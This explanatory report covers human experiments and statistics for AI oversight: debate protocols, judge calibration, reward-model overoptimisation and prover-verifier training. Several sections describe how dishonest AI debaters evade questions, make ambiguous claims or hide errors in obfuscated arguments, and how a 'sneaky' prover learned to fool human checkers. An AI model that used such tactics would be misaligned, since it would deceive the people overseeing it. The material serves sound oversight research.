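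In 2019, no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so researchers proposed that people play both the debaters and the judge. Their prototype used a picture of a cat or a dog that only the two debaters could see. One told the truth and the other lied, and both could draw rectangles to show where they claimed to see an ear or a paw. At the end, each debater could reveal a single pixel to the judge. In informal games, the honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas until one pixel was enough to expose the lie.

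Irving and Askell did not trust this result. A judge could ask both players to spend 15 seconds naming as many details as possible, and the liar would falter because people find it hard to lie fluently at speed, but an AI system might not. Human debaters are stand-ins for AI systems, and like a model standing in for a human judge, they can mislead by having a weakness that the original lacks. Irving and Askell also warned that honesty might win only because the liars were beginners. An experiment needs to show whether the *winning* strategy is honest, and that requires debaters with enough practice to find the best lies.

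*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a serious attempt at this at OpenAI. The team was fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, so it chose physics puzzles that depend on looser reasoning. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes with a debate.

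The team at first suspected that the debates were unreliable because the judges were online crowdworkers in a hurry, but debates remained unreliable with very able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would pretend not to understand a question, reply with a new one and steer the discussion away from the weak point, and judges lost track of which objections were still unanswered. The team then made each round focus on a single disputed claim. But statements had to be short, so the dishonest debater could make an ambiguous one and decide later what it had meant.

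The remedy was *cross-examination*, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor its answer to what came later. If its answer contradicts the opponent's later position, the debater can quote the contradiction to the judge.

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes the *obfuscated arguments* problem, for which the team found no remedy. The dishonest debater makes a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can locate. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds relevant and would be true about half the time even if the overall answer were wrong, then supports that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. Eventually, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to prove almost anything.

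When a dishonest debater makes a long argument with a hidden mistake, the honest debater can reply only that there must be a mistake somewhere. If one step in 200 is wrong, checking ten at random will find it 5% of the time. The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because a dishonest debater can as easily claim that a sound one contains a hidden mistake. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct flawed arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they had been using.

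Evasion worked because human judges lost track of the argument, whereas a model judge might have kept a list of unanswered questions. Obfuscation would be a problem for any judge, human or model, who cannot check every step. People contributed there as debaters, whose ingenuity produced a tactic that no list of known judging errors would have revealed. Once the problem was clear, people were less necessary. Barnes and Christiano began looking for ways to trust what a model has learned without checking an explicit argument for it, and thought that machine-learning experiments or theory would suit that work better than further human studies.

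### What remains to be tested with people

Language models can now debate, so the original reason for using human debaters mostly no longer applies. UK AISI still recommends human participants for protocols that models can't yet carry out. One of its open problems is whether cross-examination helps in new human experiments, since Michael and colleagues did not use it in theirs. Cross-examination is hard to test with people because it involves questioning a saved copy of a debater, and a person can't be copied. Barnes and colleagues approximated this with teams of two, but teammates can misunderstand each other in a way that two copies of a model would not.

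The institute also wants people to try *prover-estimator debate*, a protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the other estimates how likely each is to be true, and the first chooses which estimates to dispute. The guarantee that an honest debater can win depends on *stability*, which means that small changes in the estimates must not overturn the conclusion. Whether human judgments are stable in this sense has to be tested, and UK AISI knows of no earlier human experiments on how small disturbances affect oversight protocols. A simple experiment would change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two supporting claims, and count how many verdicts change.

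Other items on the list concern reducing human error. UK AISI asks whether it helps to give more weight to confident raters, to let raters talk before they decide, or to give them more time per rating, even if that means fewer ratings. It also asks whether people can learn which questions are worth the extra time.

Some ways of combining people's verdicts can be tested without new participants. A team that already has human verdicts with confidence ratings can weight them in different ways and see which version is most accurate. It can also use them to test pooling, which worked well in the debate study by Khan and colleagues. Testing discussion requires new participants because discussion changes the verdicts themselves. One forceful person may persuade the group of a wrong answer, and separate ratings cannot show whether that would happen.

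### Designing for human error

If people's mistakes are so hard to predict, a protocol might be built to withstand them. Geoffrey Irving makes this proposal in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). It replaces a detailed account of human bias with one assumption: people answer at most a share ε of questions wrongly, and nobody knows which ones. In symbols, if questions x come from a distribution μ,

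Pr(the human answer to x is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

In the protocol, one debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Both rely on people's answers to smaller questions. Bob can also declare some of those answers mistaken and replace them with whatever he likes, provided that his rule for choosing which answers to replace covers no more than a share ε of the questions in μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every set of errors of that size. An argument that rests on a single human answer fails if Bob can replace that answer, so an argument with many independent lines of support has a better chance.

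This improves on trying to list every human bias, because a team would only need to know how often people are wrong in total, not whether they fall for long or confident arguments. Irving is less certain about what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited, as it always is in practice.

The protocol's safety depends on people's error rate on the questions that trained debaters produce, which can be much higher than their error rate on ordinary questions. If people answer 1% of a million ordinary questions incorrectly, they get 10,000 wrong. A debate might put only 20 questions to people, and trained debaters might find 20 that are all among those 10,000. People would then get every question in that debate wrong. Irving makes the same distinction and concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough for safety.

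A team would therefore have to measure people's errors on questions taken from debates between trained debaters. The questions are easy to collect because the debaters generate them, but the correct answers are harder to get. A reader of Irving's post asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the important questions have no answer key. One suggestion in the discussion was to compare people's ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. This would catch mistakes from haste or ignorance but miss any bias that the experts share.

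The other suggestion was to raise ε until the protocol stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. That would show how much human error the protocol can tolerate, but not how much error there is. If people are wrong more often than the chosen ε allows, the guarantee no longer holds. Even a perfect score from human participants leaves some doubt, because 300 correct answers out of 300 are still compatible with an error rate of about 1%. Each round of training also changes the questions that debaters put to people, so an error rate measured before the round may understate the rate afterward.

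## At what points in a project should people check the results?

A model judge's error rate depends on the outputs it reviews, and those outputs change during a project, so the timing of a human test matters as well as its size. A *human checkpoint* is a planned point at which people test a result that a team has so far obtained only with model judges. Most projects need two, one before the team relies on the model judge and one at the end. A project that trains a system against the judge needs more.

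### A schedule

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new version of debate helps people more than consultancy does.

| Stage | Who judges | What the team fixes beforehand | What the stage decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | A few people and the model judge, on the same items | The score the model judge must reach | Whether to adopt the model judge |
| Iteration | The model judge | The items reserved for the final test | Which prompts, debaters and word limits to keep |
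| Training, if there is any | The model judge, with people testing saved versions | How much training may pass between human tests | Whether to go on trusting the judge |
| Final test | People, on fresh items, in every condition | The whole protocol, the analysis plan and the meaning of each possible result | Whether the claim holds for people |

In the pilot, perhaps five or ten people judge the same items as the model under each protocol. This can show that people misread the instructions, that an item takes forty minutes instead of ten, or that the model fails on questions people find obvious. If people can't do the task at all, the team learns this before spending months tuning a protocol for them. The group is too small to measure whether the gap between people and the model differs between protocols.

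After that, the model judge does all the judging while the team changes its prompts and debaters. Before this stage begins, the team should set aside the items for the final test, because suitable items run out.

When the team has a version worth testing, it stops changing it and saves the prompts and exact model versions. The team then writes an analysis plan that specifies the main comparison, the number of participants and the grounds for excluding someone's data.

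In the final test, people judge under every condition, including those that lost with the model judge. Testing only the winner would save money, but if people reached 85% with debate, the team wouldn't know whether they would have reached 88% with consultancy, and the bridging premise is about that difference. The conditions should also run at the same time, with participants assigned at random. Otherwise, the effect of practice can be mistaken for an effect of the protocol, as may have happened between the waves of the study by Jain and colleagues.

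### Why the final test needs fresh items

Suppose the team ignores this advice and uses its human participants to choose among ten versions of debate. Each version gets 100 verdicts, and all ten have a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winning version will score about 77%, then fall back to about 70% on new questions.

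The damage is worse when a team compares two protocols but has tuned only one. A debate protocol chosen this way would score seven points higher than an untuned consultancy baseline even if it were no better.

The same thing happens more slowly when a team reads the human results, rewords a prompt and tests again on the same questions. In each round the team keeps whatever changes raised the score, and some of that improvement is luck. If a human test leads to a change in the protocol, it has become another pilot. That is often a good use of the test, but the team then needs another set of questions it hasn't used.

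### Why an early validation expires

Fresh items protect the final test, but they don't ensure that the model judge is still accurate, because the pilot validated it only on the outputs the system was producing at the time.

Suppose a judge agrees with people about 99 replies in 100, and the remaining one is a bad reply that the judge scores above every good one. A check on random replies would find 99% agreement. But if the system writes 100 replies to each request and submits the one with the highest score, the chance that the 100 include at least one overrated reply is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The judge is then wrong about most of the replies the system submits, even though the judge hasn't changed, because choosing the highest score favors the replies it overrates.

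Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this effect builds up. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n replies and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself.

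As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy's own score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised system and the original, a measure of how far the system's output has moved. The gain in the gold score closely followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the proxy's faults reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 16 replies gains 0.90, the best of about 150 gains the maximum of 1.00, and the best of 60,000 gains 0.66.

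Under this formula, an early check also can't predict the decline, because the β term is still small. When a system picks the better of two replies, d is only 0.44, and in this example the β term removes 11% of the gain. A human test at that stage would give a fair estimate of α but almost no information about β, which determines where the peak lies. To estimate both, people have to score the system at two or more well-separated stages of optimisation.

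Gao and his co-authors show that if the proxy's score were the gold score plus simple independent noise, some of the optimisation would be wasted but the gold score would keep rising. Its fall therefore suggests that the proxies had systematic faults, or at least a less well-behaved kind of noise. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. A team that has validated its judge up to some value of d under one method therefore can't assume that the same limit applies to the other.

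The gold verdicts came from a model with the same architecture as the proxies, which makes the result weaker evidence about people. AlpacaFarm is better evidence because it found the same rise and fall when people supplied both the training preferences and the final scores.

Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results too. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data used to train the proxy to the scaling law, and this version explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But the 2024 study used GPT-4's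 verdicts in place of people's, and the 2026 study used a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The curves are a good reason to expect a peak, but a team can't use them to work out where it will be for human judges.

### Testing people along a training run

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had people test successive versions of a system during training. The OpenAI team wanted a person to be able to check the system's solutions to grade-school maths problems. A large model, the prover, writes a solution, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether it is correct. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays a helpful role and with wrong ones when it plays a "sneaky" role.

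In each round, the team first trains a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, then trains the prover against it. Over the rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems.

People with limited time then judged solutions from different rounds. As training went on, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. Solutions that were easier for small verifiers to check were also easier for people, and those that fooled the verifiers tended to fool people too. The team had not expected the result to transfer so well.

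Testing people only once, at the end of training, would have measured their accuracy but not shown whether training had raised or lowered it. Pooling the results for helpful and sneaky solutions would also have been misleading, because accuracy rose on the helpful ones and fell on the sneaky ones, and the two changes could have cancelled out. The fall matters more for oversight, because the same training that made helpful solutions easier to check also made the system better at deceiving people.

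The setting was favourable because the problems had answer keys, which the team used in the rewards, so training never depended on the verifier alone. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than one also trained to be readable, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by leaving the solver as it is and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. It reports more legible solutions with no loss of accuracy, but leaves human evaluation to future work. The transfer to people that Kirchner's team found may also occur with this method, but nobody has shown that it does.

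### Rhetoric that models had screened

A recent debate study used models earlier in the project, to decide what people would see. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) at Brown University tested whether rhetoric can sway a human judge. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both gave a factual opening, an argument and a rebuttal, using only facts from the story. The judges did not see the story itself.

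The team then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. There were four manipulations:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to a fact from the opening
- fallacious reasoning, such as offering a false choice between two options
- jargon, which makes ordinary evidence sound technical
- verbosity, which makes the case longer and seemingly more complete.

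The team applied each manipulation to each side in two variants per story. With the four original debates, this made 68.

Six language models judged every debate before any person did. A manipulated debate passed if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. If it failed, the team generated a new version.

Each of 369 participants then judged one debate. They chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when the manipulation favoured that side, and 49.7% of the time when it favoured the other. The average shift towards the manipulated side was half of this difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The estimates for single manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, but only 72 to 76 people judged each kind, so the study could easily have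 missed a real effect.

The pooled result is reasonably convincing, with two reservations. In the original debates, people chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when the manipulation favored the first speaker. Only 72 people judged the originals, so this may be chance, but the gain is clear only when the manipulation favored the second speaker. The verbose versions also contained an extra reason with its own supporting facts. A sensible judge who can't read the story should give some weight to additional evidence, so following the longer argument was not necessarily a mistake.

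People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001), which the team interprets as a bias towards the first speaker. However, each story kept the same speaking order in all its versions, so the result compares one pair of stories with another. Among participants who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest. The effect of speaking order therefore can't be separated from the difficulty of the stories. Reversing the order in half of the debates on each story would have made that possible.

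Recognising the manipulation may have helped. The 30% of participants who correctly named the manipulated side afterwards had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But nearly half of those who judged an original debate also reported noticing bias, so a general warning might mostly make people suspicious of every debate. The most confident participants were right less than half the time, so confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy either.

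### What the models' verdicts add

The team had planned to test whether people and models judge differently. After the models' screening shifted people in the expected direction, the team considered the comparison less central and dropped it. It published the models' verdicts, so anyone can make a rough comparison by counting them.

| Original debates | People right | Models right |
|---|---|---|
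| True side spoke first (two stories) | 75% | 5 of 12 verdicts (42%) |
| True side spoke second (two stories) | 32% | 8 of 12 verdicts (67%) |
| All four | 51% | 13 of 24 verdicts (54%) |

The models' overall accuracy was close to people's, but people did much better on the two debates where the true side spoke first, and the models did better on the other two. People chose the first speaker in 71% of their verdicts, while the models did so in 9 of 24. Four debates are thin evidence, but they show how a pilot that compares only average scores could approve a model judge that favors the second speaker when people favor the first.

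In the manipulated debates, the models chose the first speaker in 65% of verdicts when the manipulation favoured that speaker and in 15% when it favoured the other side. This is a shift of about 25 points, compared with 8.6 points for people on the same measure. The models were not necessarily three times easier to sway than people, because the team had kept only debates in which at least one of these same models changed its verdict.

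The screening also limits what we can conclude from the human result, because participants saw only manipulations that had worked on a model. The experiment could test which of these also worked on people, but it missed any that work only on people. Rhetoric might therefore shift human judges by more than the 8.6 points measured.

Suppose a team writes 1,000 manipulations, of which 100 work on both people and models, 200 work only on models, 100 work only on people and 600 work on neither. If the team keeps only those that work on models, it will have 300 left, and testing them on people will correctly show that a third work. But the team will miss the other 100 that work on people, half of all those that do. If it also tested a random 70 of the 700 rejected manipulations on people, it could expect about 10 to work, enough to show that the filter was rejecting effective manipulations.

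*The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) has the same limitation. Crowdworkers chose the more convincing of two arguments, but they saw only arguments that had already changed a model's opinion. The sneaky maths solutions have this limitation too, because the prover had learned to write them by fooling a model.

### Rules fixed beforehand

A team should decide before the final test what it will conclude if people and the model judge disagree. In the comparison of debate with consultancy, the rule might be as follows:

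- If people do clearly better with debate, the claim holds for people.
- If the human result is too uncertain to show which protocol is better, the team claims only that debate helps the model judge.
- If people do clearly better with consultancy, the team reports that, and stops using the model judge for such comparisons until it has passed a new pilot.

If a result is statistically significant with the model but not with people, the two don't necessarily disagree, because the human sample is usually much smaller.

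Without such a rule, a team can easily explain away an unwelcome result by saying that the participants were careless or that the debates were too long for them. Such explanations are sometimes correct, but teams rarely look for them when people agree with the model. Publishing the plan helps, even if the team later departs from it. Liu and colleagues registered their plan and list each change to it, including dropping the comparison with models. They also released the study in four batches instead of the planned two, which gave them more chances to catch faulty data. Checking data between batches is harmless if nobody looks at which side is winning.

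Acceptance rules for a model judge work in the same way. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) used models to label 17,930 turns of conversation between participants and a GPT-4o career adviser. The labels recorded, for example, whether the adviser had praised or challenged the user. Two people independently labelled 200 turns, and the items on which they agreed became the answer key. Before seeing any scores, the team decided to accept a model for a given label only if its kappa with the key was within 0.05 of the kappa between the two people. One mid-priced model qualified for ten of the twelve labels, and the team used a more capable one for the other two. The team then froze the prompts and had the models label all the turns.

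This rule is easier to pass than it sounds. The model is scored only on items where the two people agreed, which leaves out what are probably the hardest items, while the agreement between people is calculated on all of them. The required score also falls when people agree less. On whether the adviser had challenged the user, the two people's kappa was only 0.34, so a model could have qualified with 0.29. The accepted model scored 0.85, so the low threshold did no harm here, but a team copying the rule should add a minimum score that doesn't depend on how well people agree.

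*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger et al., 2026) tested a model judge of persuasive writing against the judgments of 288 people. Each person compared 10 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics, drawn from a set of 50. GPT-5-mini picked the same argument as the majority 72% of the time. Two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time, so 72% is respectable for a very subjective task, though a majority is easier to match than one person.

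The check covered one of the study's five topics and one of its three judges, and it used only pairs from the original pool of arguments. The team later used patterns in judge scores to generate new arguments that should score higher. These beat arguments from a random search in 79% of comparisons, but the 288 people had not judged any of them. A second small human test would have been most useful here, because the team had selected these arguments for high judge scores, which made them the ones on which the judge was most likely to disagree with people.

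## How does a small human study correct a model judge, and how large must it be?

A team that collects human ratings to test a model judge can also use them to correct the judge's scores. The ratings show how often the judge is too generous or too harsh, which lets the team estimate the score people would have given. Measuring and correcting the judge's errors in this way is called *judge calibration*, and the items that both people and the judge rate are the *calibration sample*. Teams usually skip the correction and report the judge's scores alone if it agrees with people well enough.

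The method is easiest to follow with yes-or-no verdicts. The items might be chatbot replies that a rater passes or fails, or debates, where a "pass" means whoever judged the debate picked the right answer. The team wants to know θ, the share of all items that people would pass. It has p, the share that the model judge passes.

### From the judge's pass rate to people's

A model judge can fail good items or pass bad ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measure these two errors separately in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Sensitivity* (q1) is the share of the items people pass that the judge also passes, and *specificity* (q0) is the share of the items people fail that the judge also fails.

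The judge's passes therefore come from two groups. People would pass a share θ of the items, and the judge passes q1 of those. People would fail the remaining 1 − θ, and the judge wrongly passes 1 − q0 of those. Adding the two gives

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Here, q1 and q0 come from the calibration sample, and p comes from a much larger set of items that only the judge has rated. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad items equally often.

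In an invented example, a judge passes 800 of 1,000 replies, so p = 0.80. People and the judge both rate another 100 replies, drawn at random from the same source. The judge passes 95% of the replies that people pass (q1 = 0.95) and fails 60% of those that people fail (q0 = 0.60). The corrected rate is (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q1 + q0 − 1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55, so people would have passed about 73% of the 1,000 replies. The judge's figure of 80% is too high because the judge passes 40% of the replies that people fail.

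With these error rates, the judge overstates the pass rate when people would pass fewer than 89% of the items and understates it when they would pass more. It also makes improvements look smaller than they are. Because J is 0.55, a change that raises people's pass rate by 10 points raises the judge's by only 5.5 points.

### Subtracting the judge's excess

A second method, *prediction-powered inference*, does not need the two error rates. The team works out how far the judge's average exceeds people's on the calibration sample and subtracts that excess from p:

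θ = p − (judge's pass rate on the sample − people's pass rate on the sample).

In the example, the judge passes about 80 of the 100 replies in the calibration sample and people pass about 73. Subtracting the excess of 7.3 points from the judge's 80% pass rate again gives 72.7%. This method also works for ratings on a scale, with averages in place of pass rates. With a scale, the first method needs a table of how often the judge gives each grade for every grade people give, which takes more human ratings.

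The two methods give the same answer here only because the example assumes a perfectly typical calibration sample. A real sample of 100 will contain somewhat too many good or bad replies, and the methods differ in how they adjust for that.

### How precise is the corrected score?

For prediction-powered inference, the variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p) ÷ n + v ÷ m,

where n is the number of items only the judge has rated, m is the size of the calibration sample, and v is the variance of the difference between the judge's verdict and people's. In the example, v is 0.140. The first term is 0.00016 and the second is 0.00140, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±7.7 points.

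*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the variances of the main methods. Putting the example's figures into its formulas gives these intervals.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Worth how many human ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 80.0% | ±2.5 points | |
| 100 human ratings alone | 72.7% | ±8.7 points | 100 |
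| Sensitivity and specificity | 72.7% | ±12.1 points | 52 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 72.7% | ±7.7 points | 127 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 72.7% | ±7.1 points | 152 |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it runs from 77.5% to 82.5% and excludes the true rate. More verdicts from the judge would make this worse by narrowing the interval around 80%. With a million verdicts, it would extend less than 0.1 percentage points on either side.

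The corrected interval is only slightly narrower than the one from the human ratings alone. Nearly all of its width comes from measuring the judge's errors on just 100 items, so unlimited model verdicts would narrow it only from ±7.7 to ±7.3 points. Correcting with the judge's sensitivity and specificity does worse than using the human ratings alone.

The reason is clearest in a rearrangement that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives. All three corrections start with people's pass rate on the calibration sample. They then adjust it according to whether the judge found that sample easier or harder than the rest:

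θ = people's rate on the sample + c × (p − judge's rate on the sample).

The methods differ only in c. Plain prediction-powered inference uses c = 1. The sensitivity and specificity formula uses 1 ÷ J, which is 1.8 in the example. Tuned prediction-powered inference uses the value that minimizes the variance, which is 0.62 in the example.

Suppose the 100 replies are slightly better than usual, so people pass 76 of them and the judge passes 84. The tuned version lowers the estimate of people's pass rate to 73.5%, plain prediction-powered inference lowers it to 72%, and the sensitivity and specificity formula lowers it to 68.7% (if J is still 0.55 in this sample). The smallest adjustment is best because the judge's verdicts are weak evidence about people's. People pass 86% of the replies the judge passes, but also 18% of those it fails. Each extra pass from the judge therefore corresponds to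 only about 0.68 extra passes from people on average, and the tuned version adjusts by slightly less than that because the judge rated only 1,000 other replies.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the tuned version is the most precise way to use yes-or-no verdicts from a judge. It also never does worse than the human ratings alone, because it can set c near zero when the judge is useless. The sensitivity and specificity formula lacks this protection because it divides by J, so it magnifies chance errors in the calibration sample as J falls.

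### Small samples and real judges

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on three sets of 414 to 494 user votes from Chatbot Arena, each comparing Claude Opus 4 with a different model. They had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same pairs, then gave the methods only 10% of the human votes. Over 1,000 random splits, the tuned method's 90% intervals contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. For three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the uncorrected intervals never contained it.

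The judges predicted these votes poorly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The tuned intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. Those from the sensitivity and specificity formula were 76 to 96 points wide, which is nearly useless for a figure between 0 and 100. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. With judges this weak, the correction removed their bias but did not reduce the number of human ratings needed.

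Lee and colleagues reach a similar result with older Chatbot Arena data and seven judges. None was accurate enough for the sensitivity and specificity formula to beat human ratings alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. In their analysis, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% to break even, even in the most favourable case, where people pass half of the items.

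Even with a calibration sample of 100, the estimate of q0 is imprecise. It depends only on the replies that people fail, which number about 27 in the example, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.42 to 0.78. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about 10 replies that people fail and 10 that they pass, followed by extra ratings for whichever error rate adds more uncertainty. In the example, their rule would split the sample into about 41 replies that people fail and 59 that they pass, which narrows the corrected estimate's interval from ±12.1 to ±11.4 points. To use the rule, the team needs enough replies whose human verdict it already knows or can guess well.

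### Each protocol needs its own calibration sample

A team comparing two protocols still needs human calibration if the judge's bias differs between them (differential error), because the bias then doesn't cancel when the team subtracts one score from the other. With a calibration sample under each protocol, the team can measure how much the judge's scores exceed the human scores in each, then subtract the difference between those two excesses from the advantage it found with the judge.

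Using one human sample to correct both protocols would halve the cost, but it can give a worse comparison than no correction. Suppose people pick the right answer in 75% of debates and 70% of consultancies. Where people are right, the model judge is right 95% of the time under both protocols. Where people are wrong, the model is wrong in 60% of debates but only 40% of consultancies, perhaps because it detects some consultants' tricks that people miss. The model's accuracy is then 81% with debate and 84.5% with consultancy, so consultancy appears to lead by 3 points. If the team applies the error rates from debate to both protocols, the corrected figures are 75% and 81%, and consultancy's false lead grows to 6 points. If the team instead corrects consultancy with its own error rates, the result is the true figure of 70%.

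Fiedler found this with real models. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key took the place of human ratings, so he could check every estimate against the truth. According to the key, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology.

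| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead in biology, Mistral Large as judge | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, measured on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, measured on each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

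The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma therefore treated many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong, and dividing by a small J magnified the mistake, giving a confident result in the wrong direction. Calibrating the judge separately for each model with the same formula removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. The tuned method got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when a judge is this poor, whichever method the team uses.

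He proposes checking J under each condition, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a comparison. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a large enough difference to warn against sharing calibration. But a small difference doesn't make sharing safe. In mathematics, chance could explain the difference in J, and the true difference between the models was 0.3 points. Shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, while the tuned method with separate samples put it 0.9 points behind. The check also requires human ratings under both conditions, so sharing calibration saves money only in later comparisons of the same kind.

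Calibrating the judge separately for each protocol takes many human ratings because the uncertainty in both corrections adds up. If two protocols each had the worked example's judge, 1,000 model verdicts and 100 human ratings, plain prediction-powered inference would give an interval of about ±11 points for the difference between them. That is too wide to distinguish debate's 10-point lead among people in the science fiction story study from no difference. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 380 human ratings per protocol, even with the tuned method and unlimited model verdicts, compared with about 610 with no model judge.

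### How many human ratings are enough?

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning the human part of a study in advance. The model rates every item, and people rate a random share of them. The plan has the required precision if

1/n* = (1/N) [1 + ((1 − π)/π)(1 − R²)].

The symbols have these meanings:

- n* is the number of human ratings that would give the required precision without any help from a model
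- N is the number of items the model rates
- π is the share of those items that people also rate, so the number of human ratings is n = πN
- R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings can predict, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.

In the bracket, the 1 represents the uncertainty that would remain if people had rated all N items. The other term is the uncertainty added by having only the model's rating for some items. It grows as people rate a smaller share, and is zero if the model predicts people's ratings perfectly.

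In Kim's example, the team wants a precision worth 200 human ratings, a pilot suggests that R² = 0.7, and the model rates 2,000 items. Multiplying both sides by 2,000 gives

10 = 1 + ((1 − π)/π) × 0.3,

so (1 − π)/π = 30 and π = 1/31. People need to rate 2,000 ÷ 31 items, or 65 after rounding up. If the model rated only 400 items, they would need to rate 93.

Adding model ratings soon helps very little. As the number of model ratings, N, grows, the number of human ratings needed falls toward n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here, but never below it. Going from 2,000 model ratings to 10,000 would save only four human ratings.

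R² matters much more than N, and it can be low even if the judge agrees with people on most items. The judge in the worked example gives the same verdict as people on 85% of replies, but its R² is only 0.375. People pass 73% of the replies, so a judge that passed everything would agree with them 73% of the time and have an R² of zero. With an R² of 0.375, 130 human ratings and 2,000 model ratings give the same precision as 200 human ratings alone. Reaching that precision takes at least 125 human ratings, however many model ratings are added.

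A team has to estimate R² before the study, but a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate. If a pilot of 20 items gives an R² of 0.7, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9, assuming roughly normal ratings. If the team plans for 0.7 and collects 65 ratings, but the true value is 0.5, its result will be only as precise as one from 126 human ratings, instead of the 200 it planned for. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R² or calculating the sample size for a range of values.

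### Sending more items to people where the judge is weaker

A judge may predict human judgments well on some kinds of items and badly on others, as the wide range of agreement on empathy ratings showed. Kim's formula extends to separate groups of items, or *strata*, each with its own R² and sampling rate.

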